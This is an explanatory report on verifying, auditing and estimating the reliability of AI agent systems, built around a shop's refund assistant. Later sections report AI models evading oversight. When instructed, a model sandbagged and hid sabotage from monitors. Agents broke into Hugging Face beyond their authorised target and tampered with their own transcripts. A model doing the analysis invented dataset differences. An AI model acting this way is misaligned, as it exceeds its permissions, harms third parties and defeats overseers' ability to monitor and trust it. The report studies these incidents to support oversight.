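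Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics with the proof assistant Lean but have not tested the system on tasks. They say an evaluation should measure whether agents find proofs in time and report completed tasks together with violations and rejected calls. A simple comparison in the payment code also enforces the price cap, with much less effort than a proof. Proofs may be worth the effort when a condition involves several tools and information that the agent cannot see.

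Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, also use proofs, but the agent does not have to supply any. They prove once that the software carrying out the agent's actions enforces the rules. They assume the model may output any action on a fixed list, with any arguments, so the proof still holds if the supplier replaces the model. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for building agents. The method can enforce rules about actions, their arguments and the state of the system, but not rules about content, such as a requirement that the model tell the truth.

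### Handing over to a simpler controller

Blocking an action may not be enough in a physical system. A reactor, for example, continues to heat up while software rejects the controller's next command. Engineers therefore use run-time assurance, in which a capable but unverified controller runs the system under normal conditions. When a simple, verified monitor detects approaching danger, it hands control to a simple, verified fallback.

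Bensalem and colleagues describe a robot that brings water to residents of a care home. It stops if somebody steps into its path, and a separate constraint limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass. If the robot cannot continue safely, it enters a safe state that its designers planned. Moon and Varshney mention older safety devices that work on a similar principle. The control rods of a nuclear reactor fall into place by gravity when active control is lost, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever caused the rise.

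Run-time assurance needs a safe state that the fallback can reach from whatever state the system is in. For the chemical reactor discussed earlier, the fallback might close the catalyst valve. An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, so its fallback has to be able to fly and land it.

The fallback also needs enough time. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200°C and can heat up by at most 2°C per second. The monitor reads the temperature once a second, with an error of up to 3°C, and the temperature may continue to rise for 15 seconds after the fallback takes over. The monitor then has to hand over when its reading reaches

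$$200 - 2 \times (1 + 15) - 3 = 165\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

If the learned controller is only worth using at around 180°C, this limit removes the benefit. The plant could install a faster valve. If the temperature then stopped rising after 5 seconds, the monitor could wait until 185°C.

The Airlock's control routine can similarly wait as long as waiting cannot break a condition. It must correct the situation or end the contract before further waiting could break one. For example, if the contract requires a refund by a deadline, the routine starts the refund while there is still time to complete it.

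Finally, the monitor has to be able to detect the hazard. The wheel-speed check on the Lufthansa flight described earlier did not detect that the plane had landed. In Leveson's reactor, the fallback was wrong because it left the catalyst valve open.

The refund assistant can easily fall back on referring cases to staff, and a customer can usually wait a day without much harm. But the shop has to plan for the extra work. If it switches the model off on a day with 300 requests that take five minutes each, staff will need 25 hours to handle them.

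### Whether three separate checks are necessary

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs three independently certified checks, because the information for each becomes available at a different time. Their example is a care robot. Before the robot senses its surroundings, software can compare its plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. Once the robot has sensor data, software can check whether people have approved it for those surroundings. In the example, the robot finds that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. Software can check whether the robot will bump into somebody only while the robot is moving, because that depends on how it and the people around it move.

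Two runs can have the same instructions and the same plan, but Room 15 may be open in one and closed in the other. No checker, however capable, can distinguish these runs by examining only the plan. Similarly, two runs in identical surroundings may differ in whether a resident steps in front of the robot. This is a sound argument against relying on a filter that checks only the model's text.

But the argument doesn't establish that the three checks must be separate. Under the proof, any design with fewer than three stages either fails a requirement or contains three stages inside a single component. A single program could read the instructions, then the sensors and then the robot's movements, and stop the robot correctly in every case. It would count as a hidden three-stage design, so no single checker that works could be a counterexample. Bensalem and colleagues reply that auditors cannot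 assess hidden stages separately. That is a good reason to separate them, but it doesn't show that the single program would be unsafe.

One of the requirements is also stricter than necessary. It limits the check on intent to information from before the robot observes anything, because physical actions are often irreversible. But a robot can read its sensors while standing still, so a single check could cover both the instructions and the surroundings before it moves. An earlier check on intent is necessary when the robot has to act to observe, for example by entering a bedroom to see whether the resident is asleep.

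Bensalem and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark in which agents scored 68.4% on safe content but only 30.4% on safe behaviour. They acknowledge that the result is consistent with their argument but does not prove it.

Timing matters for the refund assistant too. Suppose a customer sends two emails about the same €80 kettle, and two copies of the assistant process them at the same time. Neither copy finds an earlier refund, so each proposes €80. If the shop checks the total refunded only when the model makes a proposal, both proposals will pass and the shop will pay €160. The payment routine therefore has to check the total and record the new refund in a single step that no other payment can interrupt.

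### What the shop can enforce

The table applies these methods to the refund assistant. The daily limit is illustrative, and the rule numbers come from the refund contract.

| Requirement | Can the shop enforce it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on an order never exceed the price paid (R6) | Yes | The payment routine checks and records the total in one step |
| The model decides only if all records have loaded (R2) | Yes | Code stops the call if a record is missing |
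| Automatic refunds total at most €4,000 a day | Yes | A counter sends further cases to staff |
| Every customer receives a decision | Partly | A timer sends overdue cases to staff |
| Decisions are right under the policy (R8) | No | Tests and staff review can only estimate the error rate |

The shop cannot enforce fair decisions because no ordinary code can tell a fair decision from an unfair one when the payment is due. The second model, which reviews each proposal, can stop some wrong approvals, but it also makes mistakes and may block correct refunds. The shop can turn some parts of its policy into code. For instance, code could automatically refund any item that a customer returns unopened within 14 days, and the model would handle the remaining cases.

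The price cap limits the cost of each wrong approval but doesn't make wrong approvals less common. The model can still make 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 without exceeding the cap, and some of those will be wrong refusals, which a payment cap can't prevent.

The daily limit covers a different risk, that customers discover a phrase that always produces a refund. If they do, the shop will lose at most €4,000 a day, the price of 50 kettles. The limit can also delay genuine refunds. If 70 customers are each owed €80 on one day, 20 of them will have to wait for staff.

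### The assumptions behind a limit

A limit on one route has little effect if the model can use another. Moon and Varshney's proof depends on a condition they call effect exclusivity, that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the interface the proof covers. Suppose the refund model can also issue gift vouchers through a customer-service tool. The cap in the payment routine would not apply to the vouchers, so the model could send an €800 voucher for an €80 kettle.

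The layers below the interface also have to work. Many companies run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach on the computer. Moon and Varshney recommend one in addition to their proof, which does not cover the operating system or the hardware. A sandbox can also fail, and they mention a recently disclosed Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years.

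Mistakes in configuration can have the same effect. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in test environments that staff had misconfigured. A test environment is a constraint, because it is supposed to keep a model's actions away from real systems. Proving that the code behind such a limit is correct doesn't help if somebody sets the limit up wrongly.

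The shop could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the kettle normally costs €100, but the customer bought it on sale for €80. If the payment routine reads the normal price instead of the price paid, it will enforce the wrong cap and allow a refund of €100.

The shop therefore has to test its limits in the live configuration, which is much easier than testing the model. The limits are ordinary code, so a single forbidden payment that goes through is enough to reveal a fault. Staff can set up a test order for €80 and try to refund €81, refund €80 twice in a row, and make two refunds at once. They should also try to bypass the payment routine by paying with the model's own login details. Staff should repeat these attempts after every change to the software, the database or the access permissions. They should also switch off the check itself to confirm that payments stop when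 it fails, rather than going through unchecked.

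## Recording and auditing what a component did

Limits on payments don't help a customer the assistant wrongly turns away. Suppose a customer writes on 12 March that her €80 kettle "stopped working after a while", and the assistant refuses a refund. In June she disputes the refusal. Somebody who did not build the assistant has to find out what happened, using only what the shop stored in March.

### The record of one disputed refund

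The table shows an audit record for this decision. The entries are invented, and the rule numbers come from the refund contract.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Number 4417, 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 | Which decision is in dispute? |
| Input | The customer's message and all instructions, exactly as sent | What did the shop ask the model to decide? |
| Retrieved material | Order: €80 paid, delivered 2 September 2025, no earlier refund. Refund policy, version 7 | Which facts and rules did the model have? |
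| Model | The supplier's dated version name | Which model made the proposal? |
| Prompt | Version 12, with its author | Who wrote the instructions, and had they changed recently? |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 300 tokens | Did the decoder choose tokens at random? |
| Output | Refusal, because the customer reported the fault more than six months after delivery | What did the model propose, and what reason did it give? |
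| Checks | R1, R2, R3 and R5 passed, and the second model agreed | Which checks ran, and what did they find? |
| Action | Refusal emailed at 10:42:31, no payment | What did the shop do? |
| Authority | The head of customer service permitted automatic refusals on 1 February | Who allowed the assistant to decide this alone? |

Policy version 7 covers faults that customers report within six months of delivery, so the refusal was correct given the facts the model received. But the customer says she first reported the fault on 20 February, and the shop finds that email in its mailbox. The retrieved material did not include the email, so the error is in the code that collects the material and in rule R2, which requires the order record, earlier refunds and the policy but not earlier messages. If the shop had stored only the message and the refusal, an auditor would probably have blamed the model.

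Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a similar record for official decisions. Every statement a model drafts must be linked to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits. The links follow W3C PROV, a web standard for describing how something was produced, so an auditor can trace a decision back to its evidence and the person who approved it. The links don't show whether a claim is correct. Software rejects any claim without evidence attached, unless somebody has marked it as an assumption for a person to approve.

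The fields also have to be stored together. An essay first published by Honeycomb (2023), which sells monitoring software, gives the example of a website where requests and errors rise at the same time. Two separate counters cannot show whether the additional requests are the ones that failed, but one log entry per request can. For the same reason, the shop could not work out from daily totals of refusals and database errors which customers it refused because of an error.

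#### Who writes the record

The model should not write its own audit record, because it could leave something out or get it wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents with a program that sat between them and the model and copied every request, response and tool call, so the agents' own code did not have to change.

An outsider may also want proof that nobody has edited the record. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that issues a receipt for each action. Suppose an agent has permission to pay refunds up to a certain amount, but its owner wants a manager to approve some of them. Before a refund, AgentBound checks the agent's permissions, the owner's rules and the receiving site's description of the action. The receipt names the exact version of each. The agent and AgentBound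 both sign the receipt, and it goes into a log that allows additions but no changes.

Because the check is ordinary code, an auditor can later repeat it with the same versions and confirm the verdict. Repeating the check shows that the rules allowed the refund, but it does not reproduce the model's proposal or show that the refund was deserved. The signatures cannot be trusted if somebody steals the signing keys.

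### Why a replay may give a different answer

The auditor may want to send the stored input to the model again to see whether it still refuses. Even at temperature zero, other customers' requests can affect the result, because they change the size of the batch and therefore the order of additions. In *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026), changing only the shape of the batch changed the tool call in two of 188 requests that required one.

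Sending a request alone does not always make the output repeatable. On one type of graphics processor, Qi and colleagues ran the same prompt four times with nothing else in the batch and got two different texts. In one of their comparisons, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, so a different token ranked first, and the texts differed from there on. The variation stopped when they switched off one of the processor's standard routines.

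Engineers can make outputs repeatable in several ways, at different costs:

- **The same order of additions at every batch size.** In the Thinking Machines speed test described earlier, this took about 62% longer. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The method slows down every request in a batch. In a test by *LLM-42*, throughput fell by 56% when just one of 11 requests needed a repeatable output.
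- **Checking afterwards.** LLM-42 itself generates text the fast way, compares it with a repeatable calculation and redoes any part that differs. The extra work depends on how many requests need this treatment.
- **A fixed batch shape.** BlockLock puts each prompt into a row whose width is a multiple of 64 tokens. A prompt of 150 tokens might always take up 192 positions, whatever the other prompts contain. This added 0.5% to 0.8% to the response time of ordinary batching, and the protected outputs were identical in every reported test.

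The last result, with its apparently small overhead, holds only while the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size stay the same. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that outputs can differ between types of graphics processor, even with the same model, prompt and software. It proposes routines that calculate the same way on each type. Without something like this, a supplier that moved the model to new processors between March and June might be unable to repeat the refusal.

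A company that uses a model hosted by a provider cannot implement any of these methods. It must use the stored output to show what the model proposed in March, and can treat a replay only as additional evidence.

### Reproducing a decision and explaining it

If the replay gives exactly the same refusal, that suggests the stored record is genuine. It doesn't explain the refusal, because the auditor has only seen the same thing happen twice. To explain it, she has to change something and see whether the result changes.

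She could run the model 20 times with the February email added to the input and 20 times without it. If the model approves the refund every time with the email and refuses every time without it, the missing email accounts for the refusal. If it refuses about half the time in both conditions, the email made little difference and the policy may be unclear. The experiment needs the complete original input and the March version of the model, since a newer version might refuse for a different reason.

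### Tracing a failure to one component

In a system with only two models and some ordinary code, a person can check each component's record against its contract. This is harder when several models exchange dozens of messages, so researchers are trying to automate the checking.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step whose correction would have prevented a run from failing. Their method starts from the final failure, traces which steps supplied the information behind it and selects up to four as possible causes. It then uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. They tested the method on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the responsible component and the decisive step.

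Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and kept the complete inputs, which Who&When leaves out. They then measured how much less accurate an automatic investigator was without those inputs.

| Runs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 58 runs of a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, 126 runs of automatically assembled systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
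| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, without inputs and system information | 54% | 17% |

On the 58 runs, Liao and colleagues' method found the faulty step in about two more runs than the previous best method. Giving a language model the whole log and asking for the faulty step worked in 5.2% of these runs. In the other 126 it worked in 15.9%, which is worse than the 19.1% for a random guess. The results in the table come mostly from older models, and Liao and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o. Current frontier models may do better, but the three newer open models they tried did not.

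Chen and colleagues' results are the best evidence here for storing inputs, but they gave their investigator the correct answer to each task, which a team often would not have. Without that answer, the investigator's accuracy on complete records fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. When the investigator had the answer and could also rerun parts of the system, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

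This is difficult partly because people disagree about which component is responsible for a failure. Under Liao and colleagues' definition, the code that failed to retrieve the February email caused the kettle refusal. Chen and colleagues blame a later reviewer if its job was to catch the mistake, so they might blame the second model. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought had caused failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and just one person marked 56.1% of them.

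Benchmark scores may also overstate how well these methods work in practice. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that superficial features of a log can reveal the expected answer. On one benchmark, a simple classifier that read one message at a time did as well as GPT-4.1. It was better at finding errors that researchers had inserted and worse at finding errors the agents had made on their own. An integrator can use these methods to decide where to look first, but shouldn't discipline staff, sue a supplier or replace a component because of their results alone.

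### Whether written reasoning can serve as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not describe what determined the answer, even though it looks like an explanation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument (2026)*, for example, studies runs in which the final answer is correct but the written reasoning contains a real error.

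Investigators have still learned a lot from such text, especially when a model writes that it is about to break a rule. In mid-2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra and reported that this monitoring had become less effective. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

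These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide what it was doing, so they do not show that Astra normally conceals misconduct. OpenAI also reports finding no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the findings show that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour with Astra than with the previous model, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading it.

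Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a token and so can do more of their work without writing it out. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning.

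The shop should store the written reasoning if its supplier provides it, since it may contain a useful admission. If the model writes "the customer seems rude, so refuse", staff have good reason to investigate, though the absence of such a sentence proves little. The reason attached to the kettle refusal is useful even if it didn't cause the refusal, because staff can check the delivery date against the policy.

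### What the supplier has to provide

The shop can record a model version only if the supplier identifies it. Some suppliers offer a dated version name that always refers to the same model, alongside a general name that refers to the newest one. Using the dated name, known as pinning, prevents the silent replacement described earlier, but the processors, the numerical precision or the safety filters around the model may still change. The shop should ask which of these the supplier can change without notice.

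Suppliers also retire old versions, so the shop needs enough notice to test the new one. Reviewing a test of 1,000 refunds takes 167 hours, or about 21 working days for one person, so two weeks' notice would be too short for a small team. The old version should stay available during the test so that staff can run both versions on the same messages. Ideally, it should stay available for as long as customers can dispute its decisions.

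An auditor with only query access can send inputs and read the outputs, which is enough to measure the current error rate and compare new outputs with stored ones. If she resends 188 stored inputs at temperature zero and two proposals differ, batching alone could explain it, judging by Qi and colleagues' result. If 40 differ, something else has probably changed, but she can't tell from the outputs whether it was the model, the hardware or an instruction that the supplier adds. She also can't tell which version answered the customer in March without the supplier's records, or at least the version name that the shop stored at the time.

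### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law requires some of these records, mainly for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
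|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
| 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | A written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply | Same dates as Article 12 |
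| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation for the authorities, and separate documentation for companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |

Article 12 requires logs for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but mostly leaves their contents open. It prescribes specific fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies. A company could therefore keep a log that omits the prompt version or the retrieved documents and argue that it complies. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but a customer may complain after the logs have been deleted.

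Article 25 also makes a company responsible as the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppliers of free, open-source components do not have to sign an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Refunds in an online shop are not listed in Annex III, so Articles 12 and 25 probably don't apply to the refund assistant. They would apply to a similar assistant that helped a public authority decide who receives essential benefits, an example Moghaddam mentions. Article 53 may still help the shop, because it requires the model's supplier to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. The supplier must keep this documentation up to date, but the article does not require it to warn each customer before replacing a model, so the shop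 would need to get that promise in its contract.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to reconstruct what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how they audited the agents' actions from records, and what was missing from those records.

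The investigators worked mainly from a copy of an unauthorised message board, where the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. A text search for the board's name found about 1,200 agents that had used it. Based on a language model's classification of the transcripts, about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR reconstructed events by matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them. The agents' main motive appeared to be finding out how the test was scored. In the samples METR examined, agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

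#### Checking whether the records were complete

At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied the much larger set that resulted.

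METR checked the larger set by trying to trace 100 random messages to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six more, and no author for one. If all 99 matches are right, the formula used earlier for refund errors gives 95% confidence that at least 95.3% of messages came from agents in the set. But many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

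The shop could run the same check by picking 100 refusal emails at random from its mail server and looking for the audit record of each. Starting from the audit records instead would miss any decision the assistant failed to record.

#### What stayed uncertain

The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half of about 139,000 predictions were within roughly 12 seconds of the known time, but the worst was about nine hours off. Recording an exact time for every action would have made this estimation unnecessary.

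Some agents had also tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, some of the commands or outputs shown were not the real ones. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed more skilful tampering. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to delete or change messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent.

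The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. It left a lot of data out of one draft chart, invented differences between two datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The number of agents on the board, which came from a text search, is therefore probably more reliable than the number of attackers or the accounts of what the agents intended.

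METR could interview OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but it could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires being able to run the model, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Without the model, METR could not test whether the agents would have behaved differently in another situation, so its account of their motives is based on what the agents wrote.

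## Estimating the reliability of the whole system

An audit explains a failure after it happens, but the shop also needs to estimate how often the whole system will fail before launching the assistant. Its tests usually measure one component at a time. To turn those measurements into an estimate for the system, the shop has to know how the components depend on each other's work and whether they tend to fail on the same cases. Two components have dependent failures if they fail together more often, or less often, than they would by chance.

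### Chains

Suppose the shop divides the refund decision among four models. One extracts the facts from the customer's message, another finds the policy clauses that apply, a third decides and a fourth writes the reply. The customer gets the right reply only if all four succeed, and each succeeds in 99% of cases. If their failures are independent, the success rate of the chain is

$$0.99^4 = 0.961$$

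The shop should expect about 394 wrong outcomes in 10,000 cases. The refund contract allows 100, though each stage meets that limit on its own.

The shop can also calculate limits that don't rely on independence. Each stage fails in 100 of the 10,000 cases. In the worst case the four stages fail on different cases, so 400 go wrong and the chain succeeds 96% of the time. In the best case they all fail on the same 100, and it succeeds 99% of the time. For $m$ stages with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the general rule is

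$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr[\text{all succeed}] \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Narrowing them requires information about which failures coincide. Lacking that information hardly matters for four good stages, because the independence estimate of 96.1% is close to the guaranteed minimum of 96%.

The minimum is uninformative when stages are weak. If each of four stages succeeds 75% of the time, multiplying those rates gives 31.6%, but the system's true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 75%. It would be zero if each stage failed on a different quarter of the cases.

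Handoffs between stages can also fail, for example when software cuts off a long list of facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also multiply by a success rate for each handoff. If three handoffs each work 99.9% of the time, the shop's estimate falls from 96.1% to 95.8%.

Multiplication is exact, whatever the dependence, if the shop measures each stage only on cases that all the earlier stages handled correctly. For two stages,

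$$\Pr[\text{both succeed}] = \Pr[\text{first succeeds}] \times \Pr[\text{second succeeds} \mid \text{first succeeded}]$$

The test inputs then have to be real outputs of the earlier stages. If staff test the deciding model on facts they typed up neatly, its 99% reliability may not hold for facts that another model extracted.

### Redundancy

A redundant system fails only if all its parts fail. If two parts fail with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the probability that both fail is

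$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = q_1 q_2 + \text{Cov}(F_1, F_2)$$

where $F_i$ is 1 when part $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The covariance is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they coincide more often than chance. Two parts that each fail 1% of the time will both fail in 0.01% of cases if they are independent, which is one case in 10,000. But if they always fail together, both fail in 1% of cases, so the independence estimate can be 100 times too low.

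A chain of two parts succeeds with probability $p_1 p_2$ plus the same covariance. When the dependence is positive, assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of redundant parts.

The refund assistant pays a refund only if one model proposes it and a second model agrees. An undeserved refund gets through only if both models are wrong, so the second model provides redundancy against these errors. But both models must be right for a customer to get a refund they are owed, so for wrongful refusals the two models form a chain. The shop needs a separate estimate for each kind of error.

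### How often two models fail together

In an August 2026 preprint, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. In each task, one agent passed its work to another. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b, a fairly small model, and failed in 38% to 39% of tasks. The second agent used one of three models, each for 6,000 tasks.

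| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different vendor) | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

When the two agents used the same model, both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The odds ratio measures how much higher the second agent's odds of failing are when the first has failed, and is 1 if failures are independent. Using different models reduced the ratio considerably, but it was still far above 1.

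Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. The odds ratios for the two vendors did not differ significantly. The share of joint failures is higher for the different vendor, but this share is misleading because it falls when one model fails alone, even if the models' failures are just as closely associated. The weaker model, ministral-8b, failed alone in 757 tasks. The odds ratio avoids this problem. The comparison included only one replacement model from each vendor, so it doesn't show that vendors never matter.

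A bad handoff from the first agent could cause the second to fail, which would explain some of the joint failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also ran agents on the same task without letting them see each other's work. In one of these experiments, two copies of mistral-small-24b both failed in 83% to 85% of the tasks where at least one failed, so bad handoffs are not needed to explain most of the overlap.

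The 90% figure may not apply to better models. In a smaller test of 1,901 tasks, the first agent used Grok 4.5 and failed 1.7% of them, while the second, still mistral-small-24b, failed 5.9%. Both failed on 33 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent, but those 33 were only 29% of the tasks in which at least one failed. The agents used different models of very different strength, and the study included no test with two copies of a strong model.

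#### What this could mean for refunds

Let $q$ be the error rate of each model and $J$ the share of joint errors among cases where at least one model errs. If both err in a share $x$ of all cases, at least one errs in $2q - x$, so $J = x/(2q-x)$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{2qJ}{1+J}$$

For $q = 1\%$ and $J = 90\%$, the two models err together in about 0.95% of cases. The table assumes that each model errs on 1% of deserved refunds and 1% of undeserved ones.

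| Set-up | Deserved refunds wrongly refused | Undeserved refunds wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% |
| Two models, independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two models, 29% overlap | 1.55% | 0.45% |
| Two models, 90% overlap | 1.05% | 0.95% |
| Two models, any dependence | 1% to 2% | 0% to 1% |

If the models are independent, the reviewer catches 99 of every 100 undeserved refunds the first model would approve. At 90% overlap, it catches about five. The shop would then pay for a second model call on every case for almost no benefit, although the reviewer would also block fewer deserved refunds. The overlap rates come from other tasks and models, so the shop has to measure its own.

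Staff can estimate how often the reviewer misses the first model's errors by collecting cases the first model got wrong and counting how many the reviewer also gets wrong. If the reviewer catches all 59 undeserved approvals in a collection, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of such approvals. If the first model approves 1% of undeserved claims, staff would have to examine about 5,900 undeserved claims to find those 59 errors. They can then reuse the collection to test any other reviewer without judging the cases again.

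#### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

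These figures measure how often mistaken models give the same wrong answer, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often both models are mistaken. When three models vote and two are wrong, the system can detect the lack of a majority if those two give different answers. If they give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. When the only choices are to approve or refuse a refund, two wrong models always agree, so the shop gets no such warning.

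Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that better models won't necessarily make mistakes that are easier for other models to catch. Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. But choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

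#### An older experiment with human programmers

Engineers tried to get independent failures long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The idea came from redundant hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that hardware parts that wear out usually fail independently, but that the same can't be assumed of design faults in software.

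Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program failed independently. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, reports that each version went through a million tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they had chosen. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it.

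Extra versions can still help despite this result, since two programs that share some faults can catch others. But engineers cannot multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate the system's. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable systems. To confirm that two versions almost never fail together, a tester would have to measure how often they do, which takes as many trials as testing the finished system.

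The method also used to be expensive, because $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started generating many versions from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they will probably share more mistakes than versions written by separate human teams would. The overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured suggests this, although their tasks did not include programming.

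### Narrowing the range with joint measurements

If the shop has records of which components succeeded on the same cases, it can narrow the bounds without assuming independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this with a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value a quantity can take under linear conditions.

In one example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. From the individual rates alone, the chance that all three succeed could be anything from zero to 60%. The pair rates narrow this range. In 1,000 runs, component A succeeds in 600. B also succeeds in 465 of those, and C in 465. These two groups add up to 930 but come from only 600 runs, so at least 330 runs must be in both. All three components therefore succeed in at least 33% of runs. They cannot all succeed more often than any pair does, so the maximum is 46.5%.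 Multiplying the individual rates gives 21.6%, which is below the minimum.

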